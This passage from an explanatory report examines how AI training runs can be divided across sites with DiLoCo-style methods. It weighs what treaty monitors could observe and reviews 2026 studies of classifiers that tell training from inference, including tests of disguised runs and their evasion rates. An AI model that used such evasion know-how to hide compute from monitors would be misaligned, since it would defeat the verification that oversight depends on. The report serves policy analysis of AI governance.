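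This dependence on fast connections has been convenient for regulators. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes single large data centres as an attractive point of control because they are easy to detect and belong to a few owners.

### Working alone and exchanging rarely

DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, is a training method that Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023. Each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps, typically 100 to 500, without contacting the others. The copies gradually drift apart. Each group then calculates how far its parameters have moved since the last exchange, and the groups average these movements:

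average movement = (1/k) × sum over the k groups of (parameters at the last exchange − the group's parameters now)

Suppose one parameter was 5.0 at the last exchange, and three groups have since changed their copies to 4.4, 4.5 and 4.6. The average change is a drop of 0.5, so simple averaging would set the parameter to 4.5. DiLoCo also adds momentum, a share of the movement from earlier rounds, so the parameter drops further if those rounds also lowered it. This produces much better models than simple averaging. All the groups then continue from the new values.

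Exchanging updates every 100 steps instead of every step cuts the traffic a hundredfold. Groups can reduce it further by rounding the numbers they send, or by sending only the largest changes and saving the rest for later rounds.

The result is somewhat worse than that of ordinary training, because each group spends most of its time improving a copy that lacks the others' latest work. Epoch AI reports that going from one group to eight lowers performance as much as dividing the training compute by 1.5. It extrapolates that 10,000 groups would need about six times as much compute as a single site to get equally good results. By the same extrapolation, ten groups would need about 1.6 times as much, which would lengthen the 29-day run to about 45 days.

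Google's latest results are more favourable. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) compared training in eight groups with ordinary training, using models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, and found similar benchmark scores. But scores for models of this size vary somewhat by chance, which could hide a modest drop in performance.

### INTELLECT-1

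In October and November 2024, the start-up Prime Intellect used DiLoCo to train a language model called INTELLECT-1. According to *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024), the model has 10 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Thirty contributors lent the hardware. The run took 42 days and, at its largest, used 112 H100s in 14 servers spread over as many as eight data centres, five countries and three continents.

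A standard estimate of a language model's training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens, which gives 6 × 10^22 FLOP for INTELLECT-1. The reference run uses about 1,700 times as much compute.

Each server trained for about 38 minutes, or 100 steps, between exchanges. Rounding the numbers from 32 bits to 8 reduced the data by another factor of four, so the run needed 400 times less communication than ordinary training. The cost in time depended on distance:

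| Location of servers | Typical exchange | Time spent computing | FLOP utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exchange | none | 100% | 43% |
| United States | 1.7 minutes | 96% | 41% |
| United States and Europe | 6.4 minutes | 86% | 37% |
| Three continents | 7.8 minutes | 83% | 36% |

Working across three continents, the chips therefore did about a sixth less computing than they would have done without exchanges. The model may also have learned less from each FLOP, but Epoch AI judges that this loss was modest too, because INTELLECT-1 performed about as well as a conventionally trained model of the same period that used a similar amount of compute.

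At 1.4 kW per chip, the whole run drew at most about 160 kW, and each server about 11 kW. No satellite would have picked out any of the sites. Prime Intellect showed the run's progress on a public dashboard, so nobody needed to look for them.

### Larger runs over the internet

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Covenant-72B* what they call the largest training run of this kind so far. Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips could join, and at least 70 participants did. About 17 contributed in an average round. Participants trained for 20 minutes and then spent 70 seconds exchanging updates, which they had compressed more than 146-fold. With connections limited to 500 Mb/s for downloads and 110 Mb/s for uploads, they spent 94.5% of the time computing.

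| Run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Share of the reference run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 0.06% |
| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 0.3% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 0.5% |

Large runs did not always produce capable models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, Consilience scored 24%, no better than guessing. Covenant-72B scored 67%, slightly ahead of the 66% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained in the usual way on nearly twice as many tokens. But Llama 2 was released in 2023, and Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled.

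Reinforcement learning is easier to divide among sites. A model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter model that Prime Intellect trained this way over a global network. Most participants only had to produce attempts, and could use a version of the model that was a few steps out of date. Epoch AI reports that producing attempts used four times as much compute as the training servers did. This work is inference, so a monitor who classified most of the chips' activity correctly would still not have recognised a training run.

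Google has tried dividing ordinary training among its own data centres. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports that the company trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions with connections of 2,000 to 5,000 Mb/s, speeds that data centres can often get without new cables. The groups of chips no longer wait for one another. A separate program collects updates from whichever groups are ready, giving more weight to those that have processed more data. Google also mixed two generations of chips and let extra groups join for part of the run. A monitor therefore can't assume that a run's sites will have matching hardware or take part for the same period.

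### Companies that link their campuses

The largest AI companies can afford connections fast enough for ordinary training. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* says that Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and that Nvidia tested a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart.

In October 2025 Microsoft opened a data centre in Atlanta. It connects directly to a sister site in Wisconsin, according to Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, and GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* puts the distance between them at about 700 miles (1,100 km). TechInformed reports that Microsoft laid or acquired 120,000 miles of fibre for its AI network in a year, and that OpenAI is among the users. In TechRadar's *Microsoft unveils its first "AI superfactory"*, Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft's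 cloud business, says training now takes "not just one datacenter, not two, but multiples of that".

Companies rarely publish how many FLOP they use to train models across campuses, so outsiders can't compare these runs with the reference run. The companies do have enough hardware for a run of that size. At the 8-bit training speed Epoch AI estimates, the Atlanta site alone could perform 10^26 FLOP in about four days.

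Smaller companies now sell the same arrangement. Lagonsin (2026), in *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*, reports that customers can rent two data centres 83 km apart as a single cluster. DriveNets (2026), which supplied the network, gives its capacity as 111 Tb/s.

### How far divided training could grow

Epoch AI designed a hypothetical training run for a company that could not find 10 GW of power in one place. The run would use 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined in a ring by 4,800 km of fibre. It would perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP in about 100 days, 500 times as much computation as the reference run. The sites would exchange gradients after every batch, as in ordinary training. Each batch takes about five seconds to process, so each exchange has to finish within a quarter of a second to avoid slowing the run by more than 5%.

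Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel 4,800 km of fibre. Sending the gradients takes longer and requires links with 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. But the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of what would be spent building the data centres. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single campuses until they need more than a few gigawatts, because every extra site involves its own permits, recruitment and breakdowns.

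Training over the internet is much further behind. In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest such runs had used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest conventional ones. Their compute had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the largest conventional runs. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in five and a half years.

Growth may already have slowed. Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 about 16 months later, so growth between them was closer to fivefold a year. Starting from Covenant-72B, a training run over the internet would reach 10^26 FLOP around the beginning of 2028 if compute grew 20-fold a year, and around the middle of 2029 if it grew fivefold. Two runs are a weak basis for a trend, so these dates only show how much the timing depends on the growth rate.

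Epoch AI expects the main obstacle to be gathering enough chips, not bandwidth. It estimates that with stronger compression and better scheduling, INTELLECT-1's participants could have trained with about 250 times as much compute on the same connections, or 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 15% of the reference run. However, the most powerful network it found would need three and a half years to complete the reference run. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, at its peak could have performed 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. A network with as much invested in it as Bitcoin's could perform 3 × 10^27. Epoch AI concludes that training runs over the internet could grow a great deal but are unlikely to catch up with the largest conventional runs this decade.

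That forecast offers a treaty monitor limited reassurance because it concerns volunteers and small companies, who have to persuade other people to lend them hardware. A government that already controls 100,000 chips does not have this problem, and it would lose less efficiency by dividing them into ten large groups than into thousands of small ones. It would mainly be unsure whether the methods work as well at the size of the reference run, which is at least 200 times larger than the published internet runs.

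### What a monitor could observe

At 14 MW, each of the ten sites is large enough that Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites to find it if it is not disguised. But Epoch AI warns that its survey may miss many sites under 100 MW, and these are well below that. A monitor who found one would see a data centre of a common size, one of several hundred in the world, with nothing visible to connect it to the other nine.

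New cables could connect the sites. Long-distance fibre requires trenches, permits and contracts, and the companies that build it often advertise it. Casper (2026) reports in *Zayo, Nvidia Team Up to Expand Fiber for AI Traffic* on more than 8,000 miles of new American routes, with Nvidia as an early customer. But Zayo, which will own the routes, plans to sell the remaining capacity to others, so the existence of a cable shows little about what passes through it. The two data centres that Lagonsin describes are linked by leased fibre.

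Training with DiLoCo may not require a special cable. In Douillard's simulation of eight data centres, ordinary training needed 198,000 Mb/s of bandwidth, while DiLoCo needed 840 Mb/s, about as much as 35 households streaming films in 4K. Larger models have more parameters to exchange, but the saving would still be large.

The timing of the traffic is more informative than its volume. DriveNets says that training produces a few extremely large flows in synchronised bursts. INTELLECT-1 alternated 38 minutes of computing with a few minutes of exchange, and an analyst who saw the same rhythm at several sites would have good reason to suspect a shared job. Newer methods weaken this clue. Douillard and colleagues divide the model into 24 parts and exchange one part at every step, which spreads the traffic out.

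The network operator holds these traffic records. INTELLECT-1's data crossed oceans, so foreign operators carried some of it, but the participants used an encrypted private network that concealed the content. If all ten sites were in one country, their exchanges might never cross a border. Covenant-72B's participants uploaded their updates to storage operated by the American company Cloudflare and downloaded each other's updates from there. They had no need to contact each other directly, so a monitor would have needed Cloudflare's records to connect them.

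Ownership is an unreliable guide to whether sites are working on the same training run. A large cloud company runs unrelated jobs at dozens of its own sites, and INTELLECT-1's 30 contributors were independent of one another. Company registers and rental contracts may help an investigator who already suspects something, but the most useful records are usually in the host state.

Chip purchases are the only kind of evidence that does not weaken when a run is divided among sites. The developer needs 100,000 H100-equivalents whether they are in one building or ten. This is one reason *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres. Another state can see the purchases if its own companies sell the chips. Otherwise, it depends on chip accounting, which needs the host state's cooperation.

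The same paper also suggests limiting how much data can enter or leave a small set of chips. The limit could be high enough for the text that inference sends and receives but too low for the gradients of ordinary training. Inspectors would have to install and guard the equipment that enforces it. They would also have to set the limit low enough to prevent training with DiLoCo, since a limit based on ordinary training could be hundreds of times too high.

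### More sites to find

Dividing a run also creates risks for a violator. Ten sites need ten sets of buildings, power connections and technicians. If 30 people at each site knew about the run, and each had a 1% annual chance of reporting it (the invented figure from the slow-run example), the chance of at least one report during the 29 days would be 21%, compared with 2.4% for 30 people at a single site. The real difference would probably be smaller, because not everyone at a site would know what the others were doing.

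Links between sites can also fail. Jaghouar and colleagues found that connections sometimes slowed for no apparent reason, and when four of twelve servers dropped out at once, the team had to go back to a saved copy of the model. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data centers* lists congestion and delay among the unsolved problems in joining distant clusters. Engineers are making progress, though. Douillard and colleagues simulated a cluster of 1.2 million chips with frequent breakdowns. The cluster was productive 88% of the time when the chips were split into eight independent groups, compared with 58% when they all worked as one group.

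The most serious risk for a violator is that every site is another chance of discovery. If a monitor has a 20% chance of finding each of the ten sites, independently of the others, it has an 89% chance of finding at least one. For a nuclear test divided into ten smaller explosions, finding one would prove a violation, because each explosion is itself a violation. A monitor of training runs would find two sites on average, accounting for 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the reference run. Those two sites would be legal under a treaty that forbids only runs of 10^26 FLOP or more.

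Finding one site can still lead to others, because inspectors admitted there could examine its network records and question its staff. Negotiators can also make each undeclared site a violation by requiring states to declare every cluster above a certain size. The strict draft that sets this size at 16 H100-equivalents would cover all ten sites. *A Narrow Path* would not, because its speed limit allows 10,000 H100-equivalents, the size of each site. Ten connected sites might count as a single cluster at ten times the limit, but someone would first have to prove they were connected.

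### Attributing the parts to one run

A nuclear test happens at one instant in one place and cannot be divided. The size of a training run is the total computing done for it at every site that contributed, and no single sensor can measure that. A monitor has to obtain a record from each site, work out how much of that site's computing was training, and show that the parts belong to the same run.

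Seismologists also combine records from many places, but every station records the same explosion, so a single place and time of origin has to explain all the signals. When a training run is divided among ten data centres, monitoring each one captures only a different tenth of the run. No physical law relates the power use or heat of one site to that of another, so ten sites running at full load for the same month may be doing unrelated work.

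The best evidence that sites are connected is the model itself. After each exchange in DiLoCo, every group continues from the same parameters, and two unrelated runs would not reach the same billions of values by chance. Inspectors who copied the parameters at two sites just after an exchange could therefore show that both had worked on one model. Shavit's proposed fingerprints might do this without revealing the parameters, but an ordinary digital fingerprint changes completely if a single number differs, so the copies would have to match exactly. The inspectors would still have to add up the FLOP from every site they had matched. If they had matched nine of the ten, they could prove only 9 × 10^25 FLOP, which is within the limit.

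## Recognising a training run among a cloud provider's other work

To add up the parts of a divided run, a monitor must know how much of each site's computing was training. This is especially hard at a cloud provider, which rents chips to many customers and runs their jobs side by side. Different jobs produce different patterns in a chip's power draw, temperature and memory use. Researchers have built software for workload classification, which tries to identify a job from these patterns.

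### The MIT Supercloud challenge

Researchers at MIT recorded the activity of TX-Gaia, a shared cluster with 448 Nvidia V100 chips. *The MIT Supercloud Dataset* (2021) combines logs from the scheduler, which assigns jobs to machines, with records of file access and how heavily the processors were used. It covers more than 500,000 jobs, which are unlabelled and cannot be identified from the data alone.

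Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, added a smaller labelled set. They ran well-known neural networks on the cluster and labelled each job with the version of the network it used, giving 3,430 jobs in 26 classes. Most of the networks processed images. The challenge was to identify the network from 60 seconds of readings by seven sensors, which measured a chip's activity, memory use, temperature and power.

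The best classifier was a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on the answer. It was right 93% of the time, using 28 numbers that described how the seven readings varied and how they moved together in the middle minute of each job. For the first minute, the best accuracy was 83%, perhaps because loading and preparing data looks much the same for every network.

The challenge showed that ordinary sensors can tell one kind of training from another. But all the labelled jobs were training jobs, so it did not test whether the sensors can tell training from inference. Nobody had tried to disguise the jobs, either.

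### What distinguishes training from inference

Each training step consists of a forward pass through the model, a backward pass that works out how to change the parameters, and the update. Inference needs only the forward pass. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so training on a token takes about three times as many FLOP as processing it in inference.

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) reports that the weight update is the easiest part of training to recognise on a single chip. During the update, the chip spends most of its time moving numbers to and from memory, and its power briefly drops.

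During training, the chips in a cluster have to exchange gradients after each batch, which creates heavy traffic between them. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models training as a cycle of calculation and communication that repeats about once a second. In this model, calculation takes up 55–80% of each cycle, and power falls by about 30% while the chips communicate.

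Because the chips in a training run follow the same cycle, their power swings add up. If 10,000 chips each vary by 250 watts in step, their total power varies by 2.5 MW. If they vary independently, most of the changes cancel and the total typically varies by about 25 kW, because the variation in the total then grows only with the square root of the number of chips.

Inference for the public has no such rhythm, because requests arrive when users send them and the software adds and removes requests at every step. The power draw still fluctuates, but over a broad range of frequencies.

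### Classifiers tested in 2026

Several studies have used these differences to look for training. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used counters built into Nvidia chips. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around a chip's power cables. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a similar probe to monitor one chip for hours. Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated a power meter for a whole data centre.

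| Study | Signal | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine chip counters, read once a second | 1,404 runs on nine chip models | 98.2% accuracy, 3.06% false alarms |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Supply current, 10 million readings a second | 930 five-second recordings of one H200 | 97% accuracy |
| Kimpson | Supply current, 200,000 readings a second | 23.4 hours of recordings of one H200 | All 188 training episodes detected, one false alarm in 8.8 hours |
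| Kimpson and colleagues | Power of a data centre, 20 readings a second | Simulated five-minute traces | At least 96% detected, 1% false alarms |

The results are not directly comparable, because Rahman and Tajdari asked only whether a chip was being used for training, while Gargiulo and Kulp separated training, inference and other computing. Gargiulo and Kulp also tested their classifier on language models it had not been trained on.

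Kimpson's method needs no examples of training because it learns what the permitted work looks like and raises an alarm when the current looks different for several seconds. It caught short episodes of training mixed into inference, typically within three seconds. But it depends on a complete and honest recording of the permitted work. In one test with an incomplete recording, the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms, so its owner would have had no warning that it had failed. Kimpson suggests checking the monitor regularly by testing it on known training work.

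The data-centre study is the closest to what a treaty monitor might use, but it is the least tested because real measurements at that scale are proprietary. Kimpson and colleagues based their model of training on published measurements but had to construct the inference part themselves. They also point out that their method detects any regular schedule. Bulk inference, such as running a model through a fixed set of test questions, can follow a similar schedule. Equipment that smooths a data centre's power demand to help the grid could remove the signal.

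### Reinforcement learning

The contrast between regular training and irregular inference holds for pre-training, in which a model learns from a fixed body of text. It holds less well for reinforcement learning, because the model runs inference to produce the attempts it learns from.

Generating these attempts takes up much of the training time. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier measurements in which it took about 70%, 85% and over 90% of each training step's time. The paper's own tests, which had shorter outputs, gave 49% and 58%. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) gives 70–80% for typical training tasks.

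Generation's share of the arithmetic is much smaller. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) counts 2 FLOP per parameter for each token the model generates and another 6 for training on it. If the developer trains on every attempt once, generation accounts for a quarter of the FLOP. It takes a larger share of the time because the model generates tokens one after another, and chips that finish early wait for the longest attempts. In one run that *Fast LLM Post-training* examined, about half of all chip time was spent waiting for the slowest worker.

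This makes it harder to estimate a run's size from chip time. Suppose generation takes 80% of the time and a quarter of the FLOP, and the same chips do both jobs. If they reach 40% utilisation during training, they reach only 3.3% during generation and average about 11%. A reinforcement-learning run of 10^26 FLOP would then take about 30,000 chip-years instead of the reference run's 7,900. A monitor who assumed 40% throughout would overestimate the run's size almost fourfold. If the monitor counted only the time that looked like training, the estimate would be a quarter too low.

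These proportions vary. Developers often discard attempts that would teach the model little, which raises the share of the arithmetic used for generation. For INTELLECT-2, that share was about four-fifths.

Generating attempts still differs from serving customers. In the simplest systems, a batch of problems starts together, the next update waits until the last attempt finishes, and the generating chips then receive new parameters. A classifier might recognise this longer cycle, although many newer systems overlap the stages, which would blur it. None of the four studies in the table included this kind of reinforcement learning among its ordinary training workloads, so their accuracy figures do not apply to it.

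*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary for regulation. The legal thresholds reviewed in *Beyond Training* (2026) all count training compute, and none places an obligation on inference. The paper suggests that a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 if the model uses more compute for each answer.

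A treaty would therefore have to specify whether the computation used to generate attempts during reinforcement learning counts towards its limit. It should count if a training run means all the computation used to produce the finished parameters. But the monitor would then have to distinguish it from the inference the same provider runs for its customers.

### Who can see the signals

Hardly anyone outside the building can observe these patterns. Software on the machine reads the chip counters, and Gargiulo and Kulp's probe must be attached to cables inside the server. They expect that a regulator using such probes would probably need to monitor the site continuously.

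A meter on the data centre's main supply would be less intrusive, but it has to take at least two readings a second. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulations, detection fell from 94% to 32% when each reading averaged the power over one second instead of half a second. A utility's hourly totals would be useless. Grid operators may notice the power swings from very large runs, which they already treat as an engineering problem, but they too are in the host state.

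The cloud provider is much better placed to recognise a training run because it has the scheduler's logs, the chip counters, the network traffic and the customer's account. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, a 2024 paper that Rahman and Tajdari quote, Lennart Heim and colleagues describe providers as "record keepers, verifiers, and, in some cases, even enforcers" of AI rules. Chip counters suit this role because they reveal neither the customer's data nor the model, and because customers who rent a machine usually do not control its hardware or the software that manages it.

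This arrangement works best when the customer is the suspect and the provider is honest. If the provider is breaking the treaty, or its government orders it to conceal a run, a foreign monitor has no reason to trust its records. Rahman and Tajdari accept that their method would then need chips that protect the counters from tampering. Even an honest provider sees only its own part of a run divided among several companies. Rahman and Tajdari cite an argument by Seferis and Fist that such runs are still detectable, but note that the argument relies on each provider correctly identifying the work on its own chips.

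Current law gives monitors little help. A US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP to the federal government, but the government rescinded it in January 2025. Even while the order was in force, the duty to report fell on developers, and the reports did not go to other parties to a treaty.

### A million jobs and ten violations

Even a very accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms if violations are rare. Suppose providers run a million large jobs in a year and ten of them are prohibited training runs. A classifier detects 99% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of permitted jobs:

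violations flagged = 10 × 0.99 = 9.9

permitted jobs flagged = 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

Suppose a monitoring system checks a million jobs and correctly flags ten violations. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate jobs, it raises about 10,000 false alarms, and only about one flagged job in a thousand is a violation. For half of the flagged jobs to be violations, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 100,000. Rahman and Tajdari's rate of 3.06%, if it applied to whole jobs, would produce about 30,600 false alarms.

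Continuous monitoring can produce even more false alarms. Kimpson reports one in 8.8 hours, which is too few to estimate the rate reliably, but at that rate 100,000 chips would raise about 270,000 a day.

Combining evidence over time reduces false alarms. A 1% false-alarm rate for each five-minute window means about three false alarms per site per day, so Kimpson and colleagues tested a monitor that adds up the evidence from successive windows before raising an alarm. It gave three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days of permitted work. That rate would mean fewer than one false alarm a day across the roughly 500 data centres above 10 MW. But the method assumes that errors in different windows are independent, so a site that regularly does permitted work with a training-like rhythm could trigger it repeatedly.

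Providers can also shorten the list by job size. If all 20.2 million AI chips in Epoch AI's records were as fast as an H100, they could complete at most about 2,600 reference runs in a year. Nearly all of the million jobs must therefore be far smaller than the limit, and a provider that knows how many chip-hours each job used can set most of them aside. This is probably the most effective filter available, as long as the provider can tell which jobs belong together, since a long run may appear in the logs as many separate jobs.

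A treaty that prohibits training runs above 10^26 FLOP allows smaller ones, so a monitor that could perfectly distinguish training from other work would still have to find out how large each run was.

### Independent evidence

Seismologists face a similar imbalance, but they can rule out some suspicious events by using discriminants that rely on different physics. For example, the location of the Kara Sea event was evidence against a nuclear test, whatever its P/S ratio showed.

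In the cloud example, a second test with the same error rates would reduce the false alarms from 10,000 to 100 and still catch 9.8 of the ten violations, if its errors were independent of the first test's. A third independent test would reduce the false alarms to one and still catch 9.7 violations.

Power use, temperature and network traffic all depend on the program being run, so measuring them does not provide three independent tests. A permitted job that works in regular steps and exchanges a lot of data could cause false alarms on both a power meter and a traffic monitor. If the second test repeated half of the first test's 10,000 false alarms, 5,000 would remain. Contracts, interviews with staff or a partial rerun of the declared computation would provide more independent evidence, but a monitor needs cooperation to obtain them.

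### A pattern that software can change

A government cannot change the mechanics of an explosion, but a training run's pattern of activity depends partly on how engineers write and schedule the software. They can change that pattern and still train a model, although doing so usually makes training less efficient.

Rahman and Tajdari tested how well a classifier detects disguised training runs. In each of five rounds, they disguised runs, improved the classifier, and then looked for new disguises. When the classifier had examples of a disguise, it detected all the runs that used it. It detected 43–87% of runs using the hardest disguises it had no examples of, and in one case an earlier version detected only 6%. Gargiulo and Kulp found a similar weakness in their classifier, which detected 48–88% of runs using the hardest of four disguises until they added a rule that raised the figure to at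 least 98%.

In both studies, the researchers knew which disguises they had used and could adjust the classifier to detect them. A treaty monitor could prepare only for methods it had thought of or discovered. If a new method worked, the monitor might not find out, because a missed run triggers no alarm.

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detected at least 99.6% of disguised runs that used several chips, including kinds it had not seen before. This is encouraging because any large training run uses many chips. But their largest machines had eight chips, while a month-long reference run needs 100,000.

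Disguising a training run also makes it take longer. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28–69%. In the simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, the most successful disguise escaped detection for a whole day in 13% of runs, but a small experiment suggested that training an equally good model this way would take 93% more compute. At that rate, the reference run would take 56 days on 100,000 H100-equivalents instead of 29. As with a slow run, the delay would deter a competing company more than a government that has decided to break a treaty.

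Rahman and Tajdari conclude that defenders have the advantage, partly because training on a given amount of text always takes about three times as much energy as inference on it. But the monitor usually doesn't know how much text a site has processed, so the same energy total could come from training on one batch of text or from inference on three batches of that size.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judged in 2024 that classifying chip activity from power and similar measurements would probably be difficult against a well-resourced state, but more feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code. The newer experiments give more reason for confidence about familiar kinds of work, but their 98.2% accuracy on it does not predict how often a classifier would catch a state that had adapted its software to avoid detection.

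## Fixed compute limits while the world's computing capacity grows

A monitor who could recognise every training run would still have to compare each one's size with a limit. Lawmakers and treaty drafters have so far written these limits as fixed numbers of FLOP. As the world's stock of AI chips grows, a run of any given size becomes a smaller share of all AI computing. Developers also get more out of each FLOP every year, so a run of that size produces a more capable model.

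### Limits already in writing

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the reference run. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission may change the threshold to keep up with better algorithms or more efficient hardware, unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object.

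California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their limits at 10^26 FLOP, the size of the reference run. California counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. It requires developers above the limit to publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. From 2027 California's Department of Technology will review the definition every year, but only the legislature can change it. New York's law also requires safety frameworks and incident reports, and its limit is also written into the statute.

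None of these laws forbids a training run. A developer whose run exceeds the compute limit has duties to a regulator, who can demand records and impose fines, so nobody has to detect the run from abroad.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025), a draft treaty by researchers at MIRI, would prohibit new training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Some freely available models already exceed the upper limit, including DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. The MIRI researchers chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model.

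The parties could change both numbers after the agreement took effect. An executive council would govern the agreement, with only the United States and China as members at first. The researchers want few governments to have a say in changes so that the agreement can adapt quickly.

### Earthquakes at a steady rate

Seismologists also compare events with a fixed scale, but their background hardly changes. The Gutenberg-Richter law describes how many earthquakes of each size to expect:

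log10(N) = a − b × M

Here N is the number of earthquakes a year with magnitude M or more, a depends on how active the region is, and b is close to 1 almost everywhere. Each one-unit drop in magnitude therefore brings about ten times as many earthquakes. The US Geological Survey's long-run averages fit this well, with about 13,000 a year between magnitudes 4.0 and 4.9 and about 1,300 between 5.0 and 5.9. Some other counts are lower, such as 21 a day (about 7,700 a year) above magnitude 4.0, probably because of slight differences in how magnitude is measured.

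The rate of earthquakes varies from year to year but stays much the same over decades. In 2011, when a giant earthquake off Japan set off thousands of aftershocks, the number between magnitude 5.0 and 5.9 passed 2,000, then fell back.

Seismic instruments do improve. With b equal to 1, lowering the detection threshold by 0.2 magnitude units adds about 58% more earthquakes to the list. But these earthquakes were already happening, and analysts interested only in larger events can ignore them. A 1 kt explosion would still produce the same signal, among about as many natural events of that size as in 1963.

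### The growing stock of AI chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's AI computing capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in late 2025. At 40% utilisation, 15 million H100s would perform 6 × 10^21 FLOP per second and could finish the reference run in 4.6 hours. The run would use about 0.05% of the computation they could perform in a year.

The estimate is already out of date. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) put cumulative sales at about 20 million by the end of 2025, and its figures imply about 12 million by the middle of that year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity grew 2.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, which brings the total to about 31 million. Quarterly sales give the same total. They were about 4 million in the last quarter of 2025 and, according to Epoch AI, have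 grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, the next two quarters would have added 5.0 and 6.3 million to the 20 million sold by the end of 2025.

The table shows the same calculation for these totals and for two projections to mid-2028. The lower projection assumes that sales stay at 6.3 million a quarter, and the higher one assumes that they keep growing 2.5-fold a year.

| Date | H100-equivalents sold | Time for the reference run | Share of a year's output |
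|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025, first estimate | 15 million | 4.6 hours | 0.053% |
| End of 2025, later estimate | 20 million | 3.5 hours | 0.040% |
| Mid-2026 | 31 million | 2.2 hours | 0.026% |
| Mid-2028, flat sales | 82 million | 51 minutes | 0.010% |
| Mid-2028, growing sales | 190 million | 22 minutes | 0.004% |

These totals are approximate. Most of the estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, and they include chips that owners have retired. New chips also take time to install, so perhaps 12 to 16 million of the 20 million were running at the end of 2025. On the other hand, Epoch AI compares chips by their speed in 8-bit arithmetic, and a developer who trained in that format could roughly halve the times in the table.

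Spending data support the higher projection, at least at first. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) reports that Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft spent $230 billion on capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 118% more than a year earlier. Analysts expect them to spend well over $1 trillion in 2027. In the same quarter of 2026, the chip company Broadcom shipped Google-designed processors equivalent to 2 million H100s, enough on their own to finish the reference run in 35 hours.

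Growth has slowed, though. Quarterly sales were growing about sixfold a year in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but these may reflect chance or a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Epoch AI sees no guarantee that investment will keep rising quickly after 2026.

A widely quoted projection reaches a similar number by a doubtful method. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, projects that the 20 million AI chips in the world's data centres will double in number every nine months, to about 200 million by the end of 2028. But in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), the nine-month doubling applies to the computing capacity added each quarter. Part of that growth comes from faster chips, so the number of chips should rise more slowly.

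### What growth does to false alarms

A seismic threshold is meaningful partly because earthquakes that resemble explosions occur at a steady rate, whereas the amount of permitted computing grows. If earthquakes multiplied as fast as AI chips in the higher projection, there would be about six times as many after two years. A monitor would have as many events to examine as if its detection threshold had dropped by 0.8 magnitude units, but would be no better at detecting explosions.

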